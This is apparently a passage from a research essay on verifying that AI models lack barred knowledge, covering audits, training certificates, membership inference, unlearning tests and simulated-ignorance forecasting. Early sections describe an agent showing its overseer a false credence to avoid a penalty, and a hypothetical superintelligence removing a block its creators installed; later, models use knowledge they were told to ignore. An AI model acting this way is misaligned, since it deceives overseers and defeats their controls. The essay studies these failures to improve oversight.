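When the agent that forecasts noise complaints had to keep its credence in a server at 0.2, its Brier score rose from 0.08 to 0.16. Barring only the camera raised the score to 0.11. If the designer rewards low scores, the agent has a reason to get around either rule, and a stronger reason to get around the bar on the belief. The designer can enforce the bar on the camera by unplugging it, but a bar on a belief has to work inside the agent, against the inferences that the reward encourages.

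The designer could add a penalty. Suppose an overseer can read the agent's credence c in the server and adds λ(c − 0.2)² to its score. The agent forecasts a complaint with probability 0.05 + 0.75c, and after a positive camera report and a high bill the accurate credence is 0.98. Holding a credence of c instead adds 0.75²(c − 0.98)² to its expected Brier score. The total is lowest at

c = (0.5625 × 0.98 + 0.2λ)/(0.5625 + λ).

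The agent settles on a credence of 0.48 when λ = 1 and 0.24 when λ = 10. The credence stays above 0.2 however large the penalty. The agent can avoid this compromise by showing the overseer a credence of 0.2 while still forecasting a complaint with probability 0.78, so it incurs no penalty and loses no accuracy. A larger λ makes this option more attractive relative to honest compliance. To prevent it, the designer would have to find and penalize every internal quantity that tracks the server.

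Glarou and Jaggi raise a similar concern about language models. If a developer suppresses medical knowledge without also filtering the training data, ordinary training still rewards the model for learning medicine. They suggest that a large model might have enough capacity to satisfy both objectives and keep the knowledge. At 113 million parameters, suppression worked better with filtering than without, but they did not run the comparison on larger models.

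A more capable agent might notice the restriction and decide to remove it. The LessWrong post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues this about Yudkowsky's suggestion that an early superintelligence built for a single limited task be kept from reasoning about distant superintelligences. The fear is that the distant superintelligences could manipulate the early one without sending any signal, because reasoning about what they would do might give it a reason to serve their aims.

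The post imagines that the designers have given the AI suitable goals but can't foresee how its thinking will develop as it improves itself. It then goes roughly as follows:

1. The AI reads *True Names*, a story by Vernor Vinge in which hackers hunt a mysterious figure whose slow replies suggest that it may not be on Earth.
2. It realizes that it can't take its own creators' identity for granted either. They are a different kind of mind, so it has to check that they are who they seem to be.
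3. While working on this, it notices that its thinking stops whenever it tries to consider distant superintelligences in relation to its values.
4. The obvious explanation is that its creators installed the block to protect it. But an alien superintelligence that had already manipulated the AI, and was posing as its creators, might have installed the same block to avoid discovery.
5. The AI cares about the real humans, so it feels obliged to rule this out, and it can't do so with the block in place. It removes the block.

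After that, the AI decides for itself how to defend against manipulation, and the designers' work on the exclusion has achieved nothing. The post's author would prefer to ensure that the AI's own defences develop in a way that serves people, but admits to having no idea how. The author also concedes that the argument rests on one example and that many obvious, valid objections apply to generalizing from it.

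One objection is that the block is weak evidence of manipulation. If honest creators and an impostor would be equally likely to install it, finding it shouldn't change the AI's credence that it has been manipulated. That credence may have been tiny to begin with. Removing the block also exposes the AI to the danger the block was meant to prevent, so an AI that shared its creators' concern might leave it alone or ask them to investigate. The argument works only if the AI considers undetected manipulation worse than the risk of looking for it.

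The AI in the story also lacks what Yudkowsky asked for, a reflectively stable exclusion that the AI itself would not want to lift. It resents the block it runs into. The scenario therefore gives a reason to expect a block alone to fail, but it leaves open whether anyone could build a stable exclusion. The author accepts that an exclusion is logically possible but expects exclusions in general to last only until something disturbs them.

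A source restriction would avoid the block, because an AI that has never read about a subject has no block to discover. The post briefly considers keeping the AI away from science fiction but sets the idea aside because methods tested on such a sheltered system might not work on others. An AI could also arrive at the idea of distant superintelligences by reasoning alone, so restricting what it reads might only delay the thought.

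## Checking that a model is ignorant

A developer who has filtered a subject out of the training data, or trained a model not to know it, still has to check whether that worked. The evidence needed depends on whether the rule bars sources or beliefs.

To check the bar on the basement camera, an inspector can go through the record of everything that reached the agent. If it contains no camera report and nothing derived from one, the agent has obeyed. The inspector can also run the agent twice, changing only the camera's report. An obedient agent has the same credence in S, the claim that there is a server, in both runs. If the credences differ by more than chance in the agent's training could explain, the camera influenced the agent. Matching credences prove less, because the camera might still affect another belief, or affect S in a history the inspector didn't try. To cover every history,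 the inspector needs a proof, such as the one for noninterference.

Records of an agent's inputs can't show that it has obeyed a bar on believing S, because it may have worked S out from permitted inputs. An inspector has to check the agent's credence in S. An ideal agent stores that number, but nobody knows of a place in a language model's weights where it can be read. Testers therefore look for signs that the model knows S, and finding none is weak evidence that it doesn't. If 300 randomly chosen prompts all fail to elicit S, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such prompts would succeed. But an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random and needs only one that works.

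### Auditing the training data

Outsiders can seldom inspect a developer's training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws that require developers to disclose something about it. California makes developers of generative AI post a high-level summary of their datasets, and the European Union's AI Act also requires a summary. None of the policies reviewed lets someone ask whether a particular document was in the data.

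An auditor of a disclosed dataset has to check whether the developer trained on it and whether the developer trained on anything else. A source restriction depends mostly on the second question, which is much harder to answer. Shen and colleagues point out that it is very difficult to show that a disclosure is complete without knowing which missing items to test for. They also warn that disclosure rules can go unenforced, as happened with American nutrition labels. In 1994, random samples showed that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but the responsible agencies still abandoned random sampling.

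Even an auditor with all the training data must decide what counts as a match. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) needed documents that OLMo 2, an open language model, had never been trained on. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had published the training data, so the team could search all 8.3 TiB of it for passages of at least 40 words that also appeared in their documents. The search led them to discard 156 documents they had expected to be new to the model. They acknowledge that it may have missed shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases.

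### Certificates for training runs

Some researchers want developers to prove what data a model was trained on without publishing that data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers save the training code, the sequence of data batches and periodic snapshots of the weights. An inspector could then check these records on a computing cluster that can't communicate with the outside world. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for protocols of this kind. One of its checks relies on a model temporarily overfitting to text it has just trained on, so a snapshot from that moment can show whether the text was used.

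It is harder to prove that no undeclared data went in. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a developer who trains a model on private data first and then on the declared data. An inspector would have to check that the starting weights really were untrained. The inspector could also repeat the training between some of the snapshots, but repeating all of it would mean training the whole model again.

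*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to check a whole training run with less work. A program on the developer's own machine adds a signed entry to a chain of records after every step. Each entry holds short fingerprints of the data, the weights before and after the step, and the optimizer's state, such as the running averages of past gradients. The fingerprints at the start of each step must match those at the end of the previous one, which makes it hard to hide an extra step. The program also repeats a random 1% of the steps and checks that the declared data produce the recorded change.

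A verifier can use the finished certificate to check whether a given passage was in the training data. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory used. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a smaller model after training without changing the fingerprint of its weights, and the check detected every attempt they report.

The certificate is much better at catching large violations than small ones. If each step has a 1% chance of being repeated, the program has a 99% chance of catching a developer who used undeclared data in 500 steps. The chance falls to 63% for 100 steps and to 1% for a single step, which is enough to train on one patient's file. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't forge or alter the signing program. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to protect it. The certificate also covers only the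 training. If another model had paraphrased a barred document beforehand, an exact search would miss the paraphrase.

Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then query the hidden data. But such proofs are slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per training step for a network of 10 million parameters, which is far smaller than a modern language model.

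Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say that proving the full training process takes too much computation for large language models, so they prove properties of the finished model by running it on sequences that an auditor chooses. This takes 131 seconds for the operations they cover in a 13-billion-parameter model, however long the training lasted. But the result describes how the model responds to certain texts, not which documents it learned from, so it is closer to evidence about content than about sources.

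Another option is to train inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a program and lets outsiders confirm which program is running. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that the most widely available kind runs on ordinary processors, which often makes it impractical for training large models. The paper's system runs a small trusted core in this kind of environment and sends the heavy computation to an untrusted graphics processor. The core then checks a random sample of the results by recomputing them, much as Liu and Sharma's program repeats some of the training steps.

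### Twin runs of OLMo 2

An outsider without records or a certificate has to test the model itself. *Membership inference* tests whether an example was in a model's training set, usually by measuring how well the model predicts it. Some documents are easy to predict even if a model hasn't trained on them, so the tester needs to know how well the model would have predicted the example without training on it. Many researchers have compared documents from before a model's training data ends with documents from after. Banaei and colleagues cite work showing that simple programs could often tell these two groups apart without using the model.

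To isolate the effect of training, Banaei and colleagues repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They kept the data in the original order but replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks with documents of their own. They drew these from 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, flipping a coin to choose one document from each pair. The Allen Institute's original model, which was trained on neither document in any pair, served as the control.

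The main results come from 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, each inserted once. Training on a document raised the average probability of its tokens by about 2% relative to its partner, and the inserted document gained more in 85.4% of pairs. But documents varied so much that this difference rarely identified a document the model had trained on. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents the model had not trained on, the test caught only 3.8% of those it had. Adjusting each score for how much it varied from token to token raised the share caught to 8.8%.

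If 2,000 of a million documents were in the training data, the basic test would flag 76 of them and about 9,980 others, so more than 99% of its flags would be false. The test did better on short, formulaic text. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, it detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of papers from the research archive arXiv.

Repetition also made documents easier to detect. The test caught about 14% of arXiv papers inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though each figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Later training weakened the evidence, and documents inserted during roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. A change of format may also weaken it. When Banaei and colleagues trained the model on the LaTeX source of papers, the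 effect on the same papers' PDF text was only about a third as large.

The test also depends on which other model the tester uses for comparison. In the table, AUC is the probability that a random training document scores higher than a random document the model didn't train on, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows how many matched pairs a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting that a whole collection was in the training data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

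| Comparison model | AUC | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (best method) | 0.566 | – |
| OLMo 2 before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A run on the original data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The twin | 0.767 | 13 |

Real testers won't have the twin, but a training run with the data in a different order is nearly as good if they can reproduce the data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used a more demanding method that trains many comparison models. The method could succeed on models with up to 1 billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that membership tests work much better on fine-tuned models, so they may be more useful for checking a small final training set than the original one.

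Testing a collection is easier because variation between documents averages out, but a poor comparison can then give a wrong result with high statistical confidence. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, and neither training run had used any of these documents. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Training on other arXiv papers had made these 13 easier to predict, and this effect was nearly twice as large as the additional effect of training on a paper itself.

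A source restriction also rules out the barred documents' wider influence on the model, since every belief must be the same whatever those documents contain. An inspector who compares two runs only on the barred documents could therefore miss much of what the model learned from them. But without the second run, the inspector couldn't easily tell whether the model had learned about arXiv papers from the barred documents or from permitted ones.

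### Passing the test and keeping the concept

A model can pass a membership test and still know the subject its developer wanted to remove. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* makes this point about models whose safety is supposed to come from having lost a dangerous concept. If a developer untrains one of fifty textbooks on making a poison, a membership test may find no sign of that book, although the model still knows the recipe from the other forty-nine. A tester could expose the failed unlearning by running the same test on the remaining books.

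A model trained with differential privacy, which the paper discusses, is a more extreme case because it can learn a subject well while hardly depending on any single example. A membership test would then find little trace of any of the fifty textbooks the model trained on. Conversely, a model may predict a document slightly better after training on it because it has picked up the author's style, without being able to state a single fact from the document.

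### Questions, probes and retraining

The most direct way to check for a barred belief is to question the model, but a wrong answer doesn't prove ignorance. The model may know the answer but be unable to produce it in the wording or language of the question. It may also have learned to give wrong answers or refuse. *Inside-Out* found that a model can even rank the right answer highest internally without ever giving it.

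Correct answers can mislead too. The model may have guessed from clues in the question, such as the length of the possible answers, or inferred the answer on the spot from permitted facts. For example, an agent that has read a high bill will say that there is probably a server, even if it has never used the camera. An inspector would be wrong to conclude from this that the agent had used the camera, but right to conclude that it had violated a bar on the belief.

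A probe tests what a model knows without relying on its answers. The tester records the model's internal activity on many examples for which the tester knows the fact, then trains a small program to predict the fact from that activity. If the program succeeds on new examples, the activity contains information about the fact, but the model may not have drawn the conclusion or used it. Suppose an agent stores the camera's report and the bill but never considers whether there is a server. A probe trained on the 1,000 houses would learn to predict a server when the camera reports one and the bill is high, and no server otherwise. It would be correct for 96.7% of the houses, compared with 80% for always guessing "no server", because the probe itself would combine the evidence.

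A probe can also miss information that the model uses. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no fact as two numbers, each 0 or 1, which are equal if the fact is true and different if it is false. If all four combinations are equally common, neither number alone helps predict the fact. A standard linear probe, which can only add up weighted numbers, would learn to give a probability of 50% every time, while a program that compared the two numbers would always be right. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* notes that some methods of erasing concepts guarantee success only against a chosen class of predictors, such as linear ones. A model could meet the guarantee for linear predictors and still store the fact in this form.

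A tester can also retrain the model briefly and see how fast the knowledge returns. Hsu and colleagues list re-learning time among the measures for comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one. Re-learning time is the number of passes over the forgotten examples that a model needs to learn them again. If the unlearned model learns them much faster than the retrained one, some of the old knowledge probably survived. This test can expose suppressed knowledge that a tester could miss by only asking questions, as with the RMU model that looked the most ignorant of medicine until fine-tuning began.

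Retraining may teach the model what the tester is looking for, which would make an ignorant model look as if it had been hiding knowledge. To avoid this, the tester can divide the removed facts into two groups, retrain the model on one and ask about the other. If the model recovers facts it wasn't retrained on, they were probably still in the model. But it could also have inferred them from the retraining set, as it could infer that Camila Flores is a boy's mother from knowing who her husband is and who the boy's father is.

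Slow relearning can also be misleading, because a method may make a model harder to retrain without removing what it knows. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model took 20 times as long to recover as their filtered model, even though it had processed some of the medical documents and the filtered model hadn't. The speed of relearning doesn't show how much a model was exposed to. A tester who stops after 10,000 steps also can't tell what an attacker could recover with 20,000.

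All three tests require knowing what a model never exposed to the material would do. For example, if a probe works as well on that model as on the unlearned one, its success is not evidence that the unlearned model remembers the barred documents.

### Simulated and true ignorance

Forecasting questions make it possible to compare a model that is told to disregard an answer with one that cannot have seen it, because no model's training data includes events that happened after the data ended. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li et al., January 2026) uses this comparison to test nine models that were told to ignore everything after January 2023. The paper uses "simulated ignorance" for cases where a model is supposed to disregard an answer it may have seen, and "true ignorance" for cases where the answer emerged after the model's training data ended.

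Li and colleagues gave every model the same two groups of questions. The first group had 201 questions settled before April 2024, the earliest training cutoff among the models. The second had 276 settled after January 2025, the latest cutoff. The total matches the 477 in the paper's abstract, but the paper's description of the data gives 470. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups.

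Models trained to reason at length were worse at ignoring what they knew. Their remaining gap in Brier score was 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the others. When the models wrote out their reasoning before forecasting, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Anyone who judged the models by their explanations would have ranked the two groups the wrong way round, because the reasoning models' explanations referred to events after the cutoff date slightly less often (1.2% against 1.8%) and were logically consistent more often (99.4% against 96.7%).

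Sometimes the explanation did reveal the knowledge. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1.00 and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratification in March of that year. For a truly unknown event, whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration in June 2025, it gave a probability of 0.67 based on how often countries had signed before, but none signed that month.

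The gap between the two groups could also arise if the later questions were harder. Li and colleagues checked this with human forecasts made on the website Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question. These had a Brier score of 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. Li and colleagues compare this with a difference of 0.13 for the models, but that figure seems too high because it uses a score of 0.11 on the earlier questions, which is also the score they report for models without the instruction. The gaps of 0.064 to 0.097 are a fairer comparison, and they are still about six to nine times the human gap.

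The human forecasts don't account for how far ahead a model has to forecast. A model that really knew nothing about events after January 2023 would be forecasting at most 15 months ahead on the earlier questions and at least two years ahead on the later ones. People forecast each question as it opened, so they could read current news for both sets. Some gap might therefore remain even if the models obeyed perfectly, and 52% may overstate how much of the gap comes from forbidden knowledge.

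Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024. DeepSeek's training data ran until December 2024 or January 2025 (Li and colleagues give both dates). If December is right, the model may not have seen some of the answers, and the comparison would understate its advantage. DeepSeek may have gained from general news about late 2024 rather than from the answers themselves, but the instruction prohibited using either.

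The timing of the errors also suggests that models use what they are told to ignore. GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 after September 2024, and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 after January 2025. If the questions had become harder at some point, both models should have got worse at the same time. This evidence covers only two of the nine models, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its exact size.

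Li and colleagues recommend comparing performance instead of trusting clean explanations, and testing forecasts only on events after every model's training data ended. They didn't test whether unlearning would work better than an instruction. For a hazardous subject such as nerve agents, choosing a later date doesn't give the developer questions that only an ignorant model would get wrong, so the developer has to train a comparison model without the subject. That can be expensive even for a small model. Banaei and colleagues could afford to repeat the 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training, but not the earlier training on 4 trillion tokens.
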